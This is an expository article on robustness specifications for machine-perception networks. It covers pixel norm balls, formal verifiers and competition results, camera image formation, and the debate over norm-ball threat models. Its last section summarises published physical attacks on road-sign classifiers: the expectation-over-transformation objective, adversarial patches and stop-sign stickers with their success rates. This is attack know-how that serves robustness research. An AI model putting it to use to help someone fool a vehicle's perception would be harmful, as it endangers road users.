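# Physical-world perturbations and pixel-space norm balls in robustness specifications for machine perception

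## What a robustness specification states and how sensors form its inputs

Machine perception systems use neural networks to turn sensor data into judgements about a scene. For example, a network might label an image from a car's camera "stop sign". A robustness specification mathematically defines a set of altered inputs and requires the network's output to stay correct on every one of them. In most specifications that researchers have checked formally, the alterations are small changes to pixel values, and each pixel can change independently of its neighbours. On a road, a sticker on the sign, a sunset or a car approaching from the left alters many pixels at once, in a pattern determined by physics. How far proofs about small pixel changes apply to these physical changes remains an open question, and some researchers now try to prove robustness to the physical changes directly.

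### Stating the property

Take a network f that receives a photograph of a road sign and returns a label. Nobody can write down a formula that separates all pictures of stop signs from all other pictures, which is why people train networks for the job, as Albarghouthi notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). So there is no hope of proving that f is simply right. A narrower claim is within reach. Fix one photograph c that the network labels correctly, choose a set S of images that count as altered versions of c, and write:

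> for every x in the set S, the output f(x) is still "stop sign".

The specification consists of the perturbation set S and a condition on the output. A single image in S that gets another label is a counterexample and makes the property false. Images outside S don't affect it. Each specification concerns one original photograph, so a test collection of 10,000 pictures gives 10,000 specifications. The output condition can be looser than a fixed label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an object-detection benchmark that only requires the detector to find the same object with enough confidence in at least one predicted box.

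The usual choice for S is a norm ball, meaning all images within some distance ε of c. Three measures of distance are common, and an image of three grey pixels is enough to show them. Let 0 stand for black and 1 for white, and compare

c = (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) with x = (0.53, 0.20, 0.86).

The difference is (0.03, 0, −0.04).

- L∞ is the largest change to any one value, here 0.04.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
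- L0 is the number of values changed, here 2.

For an image with three pixels, an L∞ ball with ε = 0.05 is a box. Each pixel can change by up to 0.05 in either direction, so a first pixel of 0.5 can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. The L2 ball of the same radius is a sphere inside the box. At a corner of the box, where all three pixels shift by 0.05, the perturbation has an L2 length of 0.087, so the corner is well outside the sphere.

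Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the distance measure. Albarghouthi gives the example of a handwritten 7 with a small white dot added. The dotted image is at L∞ distance 1 from the original, and an L∞ ball of that radius also contains the all-black and all-white images, which are clearly not 7s. L∞ suits faint changes spread over the whole image, while L2 or L0 is a better fit for a strong change to a few pixels.

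The norm ball came into the field with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Albarghouthi credits Szegedy and colleagues (2014) with first observing the lack of robustness, and Madry and colleagues (2018) with formulating robust training over norm balls as an optimisation problem that minimises the loss at the worst image in the ball instead of at c. The norm was used there to measure how faint a change was. People were startled that a change too slight for a person to notice could switch the label, and demonstrating this did not require explaining how such a change might arise in front of a real camera.

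People who build verifiers adopted the norm ball and had their own reasons to keep it. L∞ and L2 balls are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two images in the ball stays inside it, and methods that use linear bounds work best on convex sets. L0 balls are not convex, since the average of two images that each differ from c in one pixel may differ from c in two. The L∞ ball is also a box, so one interval per pixel represents it exactly. A single number, ε, describes the whole of a norm ball. The definition fits any image, because it requires no knowledge of what the image shows, where the camera was or how the scene was lit.

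### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification for every input in S, or to find a counterexample. It works with ranges of values because S is too large to run the network on each image separately. For example, a colour image of 30 × 30 pixels holds 2,700 values, and if each may stay the same or move one step up or down, S has about 3 to the power 2,700 members.

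A toy network takes the three-pixel image, computes two scores, and outputs the label with the higher score. The "stop sign" score is pixel 1 plus pixel 3, and the "speed limit" score is pixel 1 plus pixel 2. With ε = 0.1 around c, the pixels range over [0.4, 0.6], [0.1, 0.3] and [0.8, 1.0]. Adding the endpoints of these ranges gives a stop-sign score between 1.2 and 1.6 and a speed-limit score between 0.5 and 0.9. The lowest stop-sign score is higher than the highest speed-limit score, which proves that the network outputs "stop sign" for every image in the box.

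With ε = 0.2, the same sums give [1.0, 1.7] for the stop sign and [0.3, 1.1] for the speed limit. The ranges overlap, so this method cannot prove the property, even though the property is true. Subtracting the speed-limit score from the stop-sign score cancels pixel 1 and leaves pixel 3 minus pixel 2, which is never below 0.3. The method fails because it treats pixel 1 as dark in one score and bright in the other, which is impossible in a single image.

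Two methods can give tighter bounds. Linear bounds express each score in terms of the pixels instead of as a pair of numbers, so shared terms can cancel. Input splitting divides the box into pieces and checks each one separately. For example, if the range of pixel 1 is split at 0.5, the stop-sign score is at least 1.0 and the competing score at most 0.9 in the darker half, and the corresponding bounds are 1.2 and 1.1 in the brighter half. The proof succeeds because the stop-sign score is higher in both halves.

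Real networks have many layers with nonlinear functions between them, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Where a ReLU's input may have either sign, the verifier encloses the function's graph between two straight lines. Each enclosure makes the computed bounds looser, and the error builds up from layer to layer. Verifiers can remove this error by splitting a ReLU's negative and positive inputs into separate cases, because the function is linear in each. But every split can double the number of cases, so the verifier can run out of time. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 competition combined linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with a search over splits.

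A run therefore ends in a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A verifier is *sound* if it proves only true properties, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval sums without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the toy case with ε = 0.2 showed. A failed proof doesn't show that the property is false, because the computed range may include outputs that the network never produces.

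Soundness belongs to the method on paper, and programs have bugs and rounding errors. The competition's scoring reflects this. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs 150. The organisers run each reported counterexample through a fixed reference copy of the network to see whether it really breaks the property. On the 3,373 cases of the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result from the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, but 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from another entrant, nnenum. (The count includes missing counterexamples as well as false claims.)

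Verification differs from attack in what it means to find no counterexample. An attack searches S for a counterexample, typically by following the gradient of the network's error uphill. Finding one proves that the specification is violated, but finding none shows only that this search failed from these starting points. One benchmark in the competition contains planted counterexamples that standard gradient attacks tend to miss. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that relies on such an attack to find counterexamples, found none in the 60 cases, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

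A certificate is a proof that a specification holds for one input. The word also covers a weaker guarantee from randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and uses the vote to derive a guarantee that holds with high probability. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that also have a certificate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained with certification in mind on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With an L∞ radius of 2/255, or two steps on the 8-bit brightness scale, the best of these networks had 66.04% certified accuracy and 83.54% ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white, the best certified accuracy was 35.49%, from a network with 57.19% ordinary accuracy.

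Verification results have been worse for road signs. The competition includes 45 cases that test the L∞ robustness of three compact sign-reading networks, whose weights or internal signals are restricted to +1 and −1, at radii from 1 to 15 around a few photographs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 cases, and no tool proved robustness in any. Because α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, the result reflects these networks, and how hard they are to bound, more than verifiers in general.

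### From scene to pixels

All of these specifications start from a finished image. A camera produces that image in stages, and how a change appears in the pixels depends on the stage at which it enters.

Light from the sun or a lamp falls on the sign. The sign reflects a fraction that depends on the paint, the dirt and the angle, and the air between the sign and the camera scatters some of the reflected light away. The lens focuses the light that reaches it, but points at the wrong distance blur into small discs. Each point of the sign lands on the sensor at a position that depends on the camera's pose (its position and orientation), according to a projection formula that makes distant things smaller.

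A grid of photodiodes behind the lens converts light into electrical charge throughout the exposure. Once a photodiode is full, it records its maximum value regardless of how much more light arrives. Photons reach the sensor at random times, so two identical exposures record slightly different numbers of them (shot noise), and the circuitry that reads out the charge adds further errors (read noise). *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) models the two together as zero-mean Gaussian noise whose variance increases linearly with brightness.

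A sensor's raw output needs further processing to become a picture. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps used in phones and ordinary digital cameras. The processor first subtracts the small signal that the sensor gives in total darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightens the edges of the frame, where the lens lets less light through. Each photodiode sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so the processor then estimates the other two from nearby pixels, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in the picture are therefore interpolated. White balance then divides out the tint of the light source, and a colour transform converts the result to a standard colour space. Tone mapping reduces the sensor's 10 to 14 bits per value to 8 to 10, noise reduction smooths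 the result, and a "gamma" curve spaces the brightness levels roughly as the eye perceives them. Finally, the processor resizes the image and applies JPEG compression. The order varies somewhat between makers, and much of the tuning is proprietary. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives nearly the same list for the conventional pipeline.

| Stage | Changes that enter there |
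|---|---|
| Scene and light | stickers, dirt, shadows, time of day, fog |
| Lens | defocus, flare, raindrops on the glass |
| Projection | the camera's distance, height and angle |
| Exposure | over- and underexposure, motion blur |
| Sensor | shot noise, read noise, dead pixels |
| In-camera processing | colour casts, contrast changes, compression artefacts |
| Finished pixels | the norm ball |

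Simulated photographs need to apply blur, noise and processing in the same order as a camera. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) describes a pipeline that converts a raw image to values proportional to light, applies the blur, converts the result back to raw form, adds the noise and then runs the full processing. A headlamp, for instance, sends the sensor far more light than it can record, and when the headlamp is out of focus, that surplus enlarges the bright region. The finished picture doesn't record the surplus, so blurring it would give a different result.

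Of the physical changes to an image, sensor noise comes closest to the independent pixel changes that a norm ball allows. But demosaicing mixes neighbouring measurements, which correlates their noise, as *NeRF in the Dark* points out. The mismatch with the norm ball is larger for changes that enter earlier in image formation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) studies how flat objects such as stop signs look from different camera positions. It likewise distinguishes norm-ball perturbations, which act directly on pixels, from changes of viewpoint or shadow, which originate in the scene before the image forms.

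Later processing stages alter the size of an earlier change. Suppose the white letters on a stop sign have a brightness of 0.80 in the sensor's linear scale, a dark patch of the red has 0.05, and a cloud halves the light while the camera's settings stay fixed. If the only later processing is a simple gamma curve that raises each value to the power 1/2.2, the letters drop from 0.90 to 0.66 in the finished image, or 62 steps on the 8-bit scale, and the dark patch drops from 0.26 to 0.19, or 18 steps. A single quantity, the share of light lost, determines both changes, whereas in an L∞ ball each pixel varies separately.

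Many vehicles also carry a lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Its output is a cloud of points in space instead of a grid of pixels. A specification for a network that takes this point cloud as input has to state which points may move and which may appear or vanish.

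## Why physical changes fall outside a norm ball

A passing cloud or a slight turn of the camera can leave a stop sign readable but move its image far in pixel space. In that space, a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness).

### Measuring three changes

Suppose the sun comes out and each of an image's 150,528 values rises by 0.1. (Real light multiplies values, but a uniform shift keeps the arithmetic simple. Assume also that no value started above 0.9, so none would exceed the maximum.) The change has an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8.

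Now suppose the photograph contains a vertical edge from top to bottom, black on the left and white on the right, and the camera turns just enough to move the edge by one pixel. A column of 224 pixels changes from white to black. All 672 values in that column change by 1, so L∞ is 1 and L2 is √672, or about 25.9.

Finally, an attacker might control the content of a 32 × 32 pixel patch, which covers 2% of the image and holds 3,072 values. Each value can change by up to 1, so the L2 norm of the change can reach √3,072, or about 55.4.

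| Change | Values that change | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up by 0.1 | 150,528 | 0.1 | 38.8 |
| Edge moves by one pixel | 672 | 1 | 25.9 |
| 32 × 32 patch | up to 3,072 | up to 1 | up to 55.4 |
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 150,528 | 0.031 | 12.2 |

The last row is a corner of the L∞ ball of radius 8/255, the larger of the two radii in the certified results for CIFAR-10. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) also uses 8/255, with an L2 radius of 0.5, for 32 × 32 pixel images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 4/255 and an L2 radius of 2.0 for photographs of subjects such as flowers, cars and aircraft. The brightness shift is three times the L∞ radius of 8/255, and the edge and the patch are each 32 times that radius. In the L2 norm, the brightness shift is 19 times the radius of 2.0, the edge is 13 times and the patch is 28 times.

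An L2 ball of radius 2.0 has room for a uniform brightness shift of about 1.3 steps on the 8-bit scale, or for four channel values to go from minimum to maximum, which is just over one pixel. In an L∞ ball of radius 8/255, an edge can move by one pixel only if its two sides differ by no more than eight steps, and an edge that faint is hard to see.

In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every photograph in the CIFAR-10 test set and measured how far each result was from its original. Every altered photograph fell outside the usual L1, L2 and L∞ limits, although people would give it the same label as the original.

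Attackers also make large changes so that a camera can capture them. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that digital attacks tend to spread a faint perturbation over the whole image, and that cameras have trouble capturing anything so faint. Physical attacks therefore usually rely on plainly visible patterns.

### Enlarging the ball

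For an L∞ ball to contain the change caused by the moving edge, ε must be 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. The specification would then require the network to output "stop sign" for every input.

An L2 ball of radius 25.9 also contains the moved edge and excludes most images, but it is still too large. Suppose the photograph shows a speed-limit sign with a black "30" on white, the digits about 55 pixels tall. Closing the two gaps on the left side of the 3 turns it into an 8. Two strokes of 4 × 25 pixels are enough. They change 200 pixels, or 600 values, for an L2 size of √600 ≈ 24.5. The ball therefore also contains a photograph of an "80" sign, and any network that reads that sign correctly violates the specification.

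Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) state in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that a radius ε is sensible only if any two images with different correct labels lie at least 2ε apart. Otherwise their balls overlap, and an image in the overlap would need both labels. In L∞ no two images are more than 1 apart, so no pair with different labels can meet this condition when ε is above 0.5.

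Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* when they attacked what was then the best defended network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its training protected it against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Their attack changed only background pixels more than two steps from a pen stroke. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. The altered images were so far from the originals that norm balls large enough to include them would also have contained images of other digits. They concluded that better norm-ball defences were unlikely to stop this attack.

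The brightness shift is a milder case. An L∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains it, and changing each value by at most 0.1 can't turn a black-on-white "30" into a clear "80". The ball is still a poor description of the shift.

### Pixels that change together

A single number determines the brightness shift. If that number ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, the changed images form a straight line segment in a 150,528-dimensional space. The L∞ ball around the segment is a box in which each value can vary independently, so it also contains images with a faint checkerboard, faint writing, or every letter darker and every background pixel brighter.

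These extra images matter when a network relies on contrast. One such network might average half of the values (the letters), subtract the average of the other half (the background) and answer "stop sign" if the difference is positive. For the original photograph, the difference is 0.15. A brightness shift changes both averages equally and leaves the difference at 0.15, so the network is robust to any such shift. But the box also contains an image in which the letters are 0.1 darker and the background is 0.1 brighter, which lowers the difference to −0.05. A verifier would correctly report this image as a violation of the specification, but no change in the light would produce it.

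Tighter bounds can't help, because the perturbation set itself contains physically impossible images. A better verifier would only find the counterexample sooner. One reason Durand and colleagues give for verifying camera motion directly is that a large ball may contain the changed images but drops the constraints that define the transformation, which makes the bounds too loose to prove robustness.

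Having few parameters also changes how one searches for counterexamples. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe a rotation and shift with three numbers: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical one. They tried 31 angles and 5 distances in each direction, which makes 775 versions of each image. A pixel ball has too many dimensions to search this way. Gradient attacks work well in norm balls but were poor at finding rotations and shifts that cause errors. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 62.69% with 200 gradient steps per image, to 20.13% with the worst of ten random tries, and to 2.80% with the full grid search. The network's error has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient search gets stuck on one of them.

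A physical change with few parameters can still produce a set of images with a complicated shape in pixel space. For example, the average of two rotated copies of a stop sign is a double exposure, not a rotated stop sign. The set of rotated images is therefore not convex, so methods built on linear bounds can't handle it as directly as they handle a box.

### Noise and rounding

Some real changes fit in a small norm ball. When a processor stores a pixel value in 8 bits, rounding moves it by at most half a step, and the error in one value is nearly independent of the error in the next. An L∞ ball of radius 0.5/255 contains every possible result, so a robustness proof at radius 2/255 covers rounding completely.

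Sensor noise is nearly as good a match if the radius is large enough for the noise. Suppose each value has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of one 8-bit step. The largest of the 150,528 errors will typically be about 4.5 steps, so an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains practically every noisy copy of the photograph. A ball of radius 2/255 contains practically none, since about 6,800 values will be off by more than two steps. If the noise doubles, about ten values will lie outside the larger ball's range too.

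*A Guide to Robust Generalization* lists sensor noise, blur and conversion between file formats as accidental changes that can be too subtle to see. Blur is that subtle only where the image is smooth. Averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours changes the values beside a black-white edge by a third of the full range, or 85 of 255 steps.

A ball that contains the noise also contains much worse images. For example, suppose a score adds up all the values with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the score grows with the square root of the number of values. In the worst image in the ball, every error pushes the score in the same direction, so none cancel. If the ball's radius equals the standard deviation of the noise, this image moves the score 388 times as far as typical noise does. A proof over the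 ball is therefore more than enough to cover noise, but a counterexample is little evidence that noise will ever cause the error.

### Evidence on transfer

In most experiments, networks that resist perturbations within a small ball have not tended to resist rotations and shifts too, so a certificate for a small ball is probably not indirect evidence about how a network handles those physical changes.

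Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained on worst-case L∞ perturbations. Their attack could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels, about a tenth of its width. Under this attack, the ordinary network's accuracy on MNIST was 26.02% and the L∞-trained network's was 1.20%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 2.80% and 6.02%. Thirty degrees is a steep tilt for a road sign, but the L∞-trained network also did worse on MNIST under shifts alone, with 34.13% accuracy against the ordinary network's 89.80%. Engstrom and colleagues called robustness to L∞ perturbations and robustness to rotations and shifts "largely orthogonal".

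Rowe and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a later training method. They also added an attack that rotates and shifts the image, then applies an L∞ perturbation of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still labelled correctly.

| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | Rotation and shift | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 93.68 | 0.00 | 25.94 | 0.00 |
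| L∞ | 84.92 | 56.63 | 18.51 | 4.49 |
| rotation and shift | 94.91 | 0.01 | 81.98 | 0.00 |
| a mixture of all three attacks | 83.65 | 54.00 | 76.01 | 40.24 |

L∞ training left this network less robust to rotations and shifts than no defence did. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, the same kind of training had helped slightly. The two studies used different networks and search grids, so it is unclear whether L∞ training helps or hurts, but neither study found meaningful protection. Training against rotations did not protect against L∞ attacks either.

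The last column matters in practice because a camera that turns still has noise. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports a parallel result for patches. ResNet-50, a standard network, kept 60.85% accuracy under patch attacks but 12.49% once the images also had impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Two transformer networks did much better. Testing one kind of change at a time can make a network look safer than it is.

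Xie and colleagues give a geometric explanation of why robustness to colour changes can conflict with robustness to small L2 perturbations. It uses the gradient g of the network's error, which lists how strongly the error responds to each value in the image. An L2 perturbation of small size ε can raise the error by about ε times the length of g, so robustness to such perturbations requires a short gradient. Colour changes move the image in only a few directions, and small ones barely change the error if g is perpendicular to all of those directions. But the network must also respond to the direction u that distinguishes one class from another, so the product of g and u must be at least some margin C. The shortest gradient that meets this requirement points along u and has length C/|u|. If g must also be perpendicular to the colour directions, its length is at least C/d, where d is the distance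 from u to the space that those directions span. If the angle between u and that space is 30 degrees, d is half of |u|, so the colour requirement doubles the minimum length of the gradient and therefore the network's minimum sensitivity to small L2 perturbations.

The tradeoff disappears if colour is unrelated to the class, but people recognise a stop sign partly by its red. The theorem holds for small changes and for norms strictly between L1 and L∞, so it covers L2 but not L∞. The experiments in *TaFD* used L∞ and showed the same tradeoff. Xie and colleagues trained networks against both L∞ and colour attacks on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. The RAMP method reached 25.5% accuracy under the L∞ attack and 2.9% under the colour attack, while MNG reached 4.7% and 30.3%. Their own method, which sends each image to a specialised branch of the network, reached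 13.6% and 37.4%.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports more encouraging results. It tests 80 combinations of pretrained network and training objective, all trained at an L∞ radius of 4/255, on unaltered images, on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, and on common corruptions such as snow, blur, contrast changes and JPEG compression. The average rank correlation between accuracies on these five kinds of test was about 0.80, so a network that did well on one usually did well on the others. On two of the six datasets, the best network stayed above 80% accuracy on all five. This is evidence that some robustness is shared. It is weaker evidence about the effect of L∞ training, because all 80 networks had it and there was no group without it for comparison. Three of the five tests also use norm balls, none of the five involves rotation or a change of viewpoint, and the average ignores the sign of each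 correlation. Rankings can also correlate when accuracy is low on every test.

### The dispute over norm balls

Gilmer and colleagues object to the norm ball as a threat model, meaning a description of what a real attacker can do. By their count, well over fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by up to ε. They looked for a real product or service in which an attack would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past a program that recognises the footage, because viewers will put up with the cropping. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. Either method works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

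They also describe an attack that involves no perturbation, in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the network gets one wrong. Many defences lower accuracy on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in part. He thought the number of errors a network makes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and that developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness by estimating how often attackers will be present. For one defended network, the break-even point was 7.1%. If attackers were present less often than that, the undefended network was the better choice. Goodfellow had also helped introduce the norm ball as an easily evaluated toy problem, in the hope that its solutions would carry over to other problems, but according to the 2018 paper they had not.

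Five years later, Mangal and colleagues published a defence of the norm ball. Critics call it too weak, because real attackers don't stay inside it, and too strong, because few attackers control every pixel. Mangal and colleagues mainly reply that robustness in a small ball is a minimal requirement. A network whose answer flips when nothing visible has changed must be relying on features irrelevant to the answer, and that is a fault whether or not anyone exploits it. This reply answers the security objections well because it doesn't depend on an attacker. But although failing a minimal requirement can disqualify a network, a certificate that the network meets it doesn't show that the network is safe on a road.

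A second argument is that a certificate rules out every attack in the ball, including those nobody has invented yet. Defences tested only by attacking them have a poor record, and Gilmer and colleagues themselves count 18 that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. Certificates therefore answer the complaint about unreliable results, but not the complaint about relevance.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can write down a formal definition of "looks the same to a person". Using a second network as the judge wouldn't help, because an attacker could fool both at once. They are probably right about similarity in general, but "the same sign, turned by up to 10 degrees" and "the same sign, 20% darker" both have exact definitions. Their argument is therefore a reason to use sets with a precise formula, of which the pixel ball is only one.

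Their claim that norm-ball robustness is the "bedrock" for other kinds combines two ideas. The first is that networks robust in a norm ball also become more robust elsewhere, but the results on rotations and shifts are evidence against this. The second is that the same mathematics applies to other kinds of robustness, and this is well supported. Rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels form a box with three dimensions instead of 150,528. The box contains only rotated and shifted copies of the sign, however far those copies are from the original in pixel space. The difficulty is now in the formula that turns three numbers into pixels, which a verifier must also bound.

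This approach is less general than a norm ball, because each physical change needs its own formula. Training has the same limitation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that defences against particular transformations generally exploit properties of those transformations and have not led to a method that works across different kinds of natural variation.

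## Stickers and printed patches on road signs

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign chooses its pattern, which can have thousands of free values, like a perturbation in a norm ball. But how the sticker looks in a photograph also depends on a few physical quantities that the attacker doesn't control, such as the lighting and the camera's distance and angle. A pattern that makes a network misclassify the sign in one photograph may therefore have no effect in the next.

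### What a printed pattern has to survive

A camera captures less detail on a sign that is farther away. Suppose an object 1 metre wide spans 100 pixels from 10 metres away. A stop sign 76 cm tall then spans 152 pixels at 5 metres, where each pixel covers half a centimetre of the sign, and about 25 pixels at 30 metres, where each covers 3 cm. Each pixel averages the light that falls on it, so a pattern of 1 cm dots that is clear at 5 metres blends into a uniform colour at 30 metres.

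Viewing the sign from 60 degrees to the side halves its apparent width. A cloud darkens the sticker along with the sign. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and two prints of the same file may differ. The attacker also can't control the background, which changes as the car moves.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how well ordinary digital attacks still work after the images are printed and photographed. They changed each pixel value by no more than a set limit, which ranged from 2 to 16 steps on the 8-bit scale across tests. They printed the altered images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight in normal indoor light. Codes in the corners of each page let software correct the remaining tilt and crop each picture to its original size. A standard classifier, Inception v3, then labelled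 the results, with 102 images selected for each test.

With pixel changes of up to 16 intensity levels, an attack that takes a single gradient step left the classifier with 36.3% accuracy on the digital files and 36.4% on the photographs. Accuracy on photographs of unaltered images was 79.8%. Another attack, which takes many small steps towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, reduced accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files but only to 60.0% on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues think that many-step attacks depend on finely matched pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. In simulations, changes of brightness and contrast had little effect on either attack, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could stop 80% to 90% of the images from many-step attacks from fooling the classifier.

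Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches, which makes it harder to fool than a phone held straight in front of a page. They applied three standard attacks to photographs of stop signs, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, these distances were equivalent to a few metres from a real sign. They then ran YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects, on the photographs. At 0.5 metres, one attack reduced the share of signs that YOLO detected from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread such a sign only within a small range of distances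 and would make the right decision most of the time.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, mainly because none of these attacks used more than one view to choose the pattern. Lu and colleagues themselves asked whether someone could construct a pattern that works in most viewing conditions. YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection further. One coarser pattern, which they had designed against a sign classifier, worked better from further away, cutting detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres.

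### Averaging over viewing conditions

A method for doing so appeared the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named it expectation over transformation. It chooses the pattern that does best on average over a range of simulated views. With the additions that later work on road signs made, its general form is:

A sticker attack on a road sign chooses the pattern p, confined to a mask M, that maximises the average over views t of log P(target | A(p, t)) − λ · visibility(p) − printing error(p).

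Here t stands for one combination of distance, angle, light and so on, and A(p, t) is the image the camera would record. P(target | A(p, t)) is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label. The mask M marks where the pattern may go, such as two strips on the face of the sign. The visibility term keeps the altered object close to the original, and λ is the weight of that term. The last term penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

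Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.98 at one distance and 0.02 at two others, while a second pattern gives it 0.6 at all three. An attack optimized for the first distance alone would produce the first pattern. Expectation over transformation selects the second, because its average log probability is −0.5, compared with −2.6 for the first.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen target labels. On average, the classifier gave an altered image the target label in 96.4% of 1,000 random views, which included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes of scale from 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and small changes of brightness. They then 3D-printed a turtle patterned so that the network would classify it as a rifle, and a baseball patterned to be classified as an espresso. For these objects, the simulated views covered every orientation,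 light from half to twice the normal level, and errors of up to 30% in the strength of each printed colour. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, as another wrong object in 16 and correctly in 2. For the baseball, the corresponding numbers were 59, 31 and 10. The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

The method has limits for the attacker too. Covering a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change, and the attack is not guaranteed to work outside that range. Even within the range, it can fail from some views despite a high average.

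A robustness specification is much stricter than this average, because one pattern that causes an error in a single view violates it. Such a counterexample may be useless to an attacker if the system classifies the sign correctly in the next video frame.

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues also averaged over scenes. Their patch replaces part of the picture and doesn't need to be faint. They chose its content to work across many photographs and positions, so an attacker can use it without having seen the scene beforehand. In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Inserting a picture of a real toaster was much less effective.

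A classifier of this kind has to give a whole scene one label, so the patch only has to stand out more than everything else. Brown and colleagues expected that a detector, which labels each object separately, would report a toaster and still detect the banana. A sticker on a stop sign is different because it alters the object the detector must detect. Brown and colleagues also advised keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright, and when they tried it on another company's phone app, it worked only if it filled a large part of the picture.

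### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to full-sized road signs. They used a mask to keep the changes on the sign, and shaped some of the patterns like graffiti so that passers-by would ignore them. They averaged over real photographs of signs from different distances and angles as well as simulated variations, because a simulation may miss physical effects.

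"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" describes attacks on two classifiers built for the study. The first recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. The second, which was 95.7% accurate, was trained on a German dataset in which American stop signs replaced the German ones. An attack succeeded if the first classifier read the stop sign as a 45 speed limit sign, or if the second read it as an 80 speed limit sign.

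The stationary test used 15 camera positions between 5 and 40 feet from the sign, with angles up to 60 degrees at the shortest distance. In the drive-by test, a phone mounted on a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour filmed the sign from about 250 feet away until the car passed it. The classifier labelled every tenth frame. The American network read the unaltered stop sign correctly in all these tests.

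| Network | Pattern on the stop sign | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | faint changes on a full-size poster | 100% | 100% |
| American | graffiti-like lettering | 66.67% | not tested |
| American | black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| German | black and white stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

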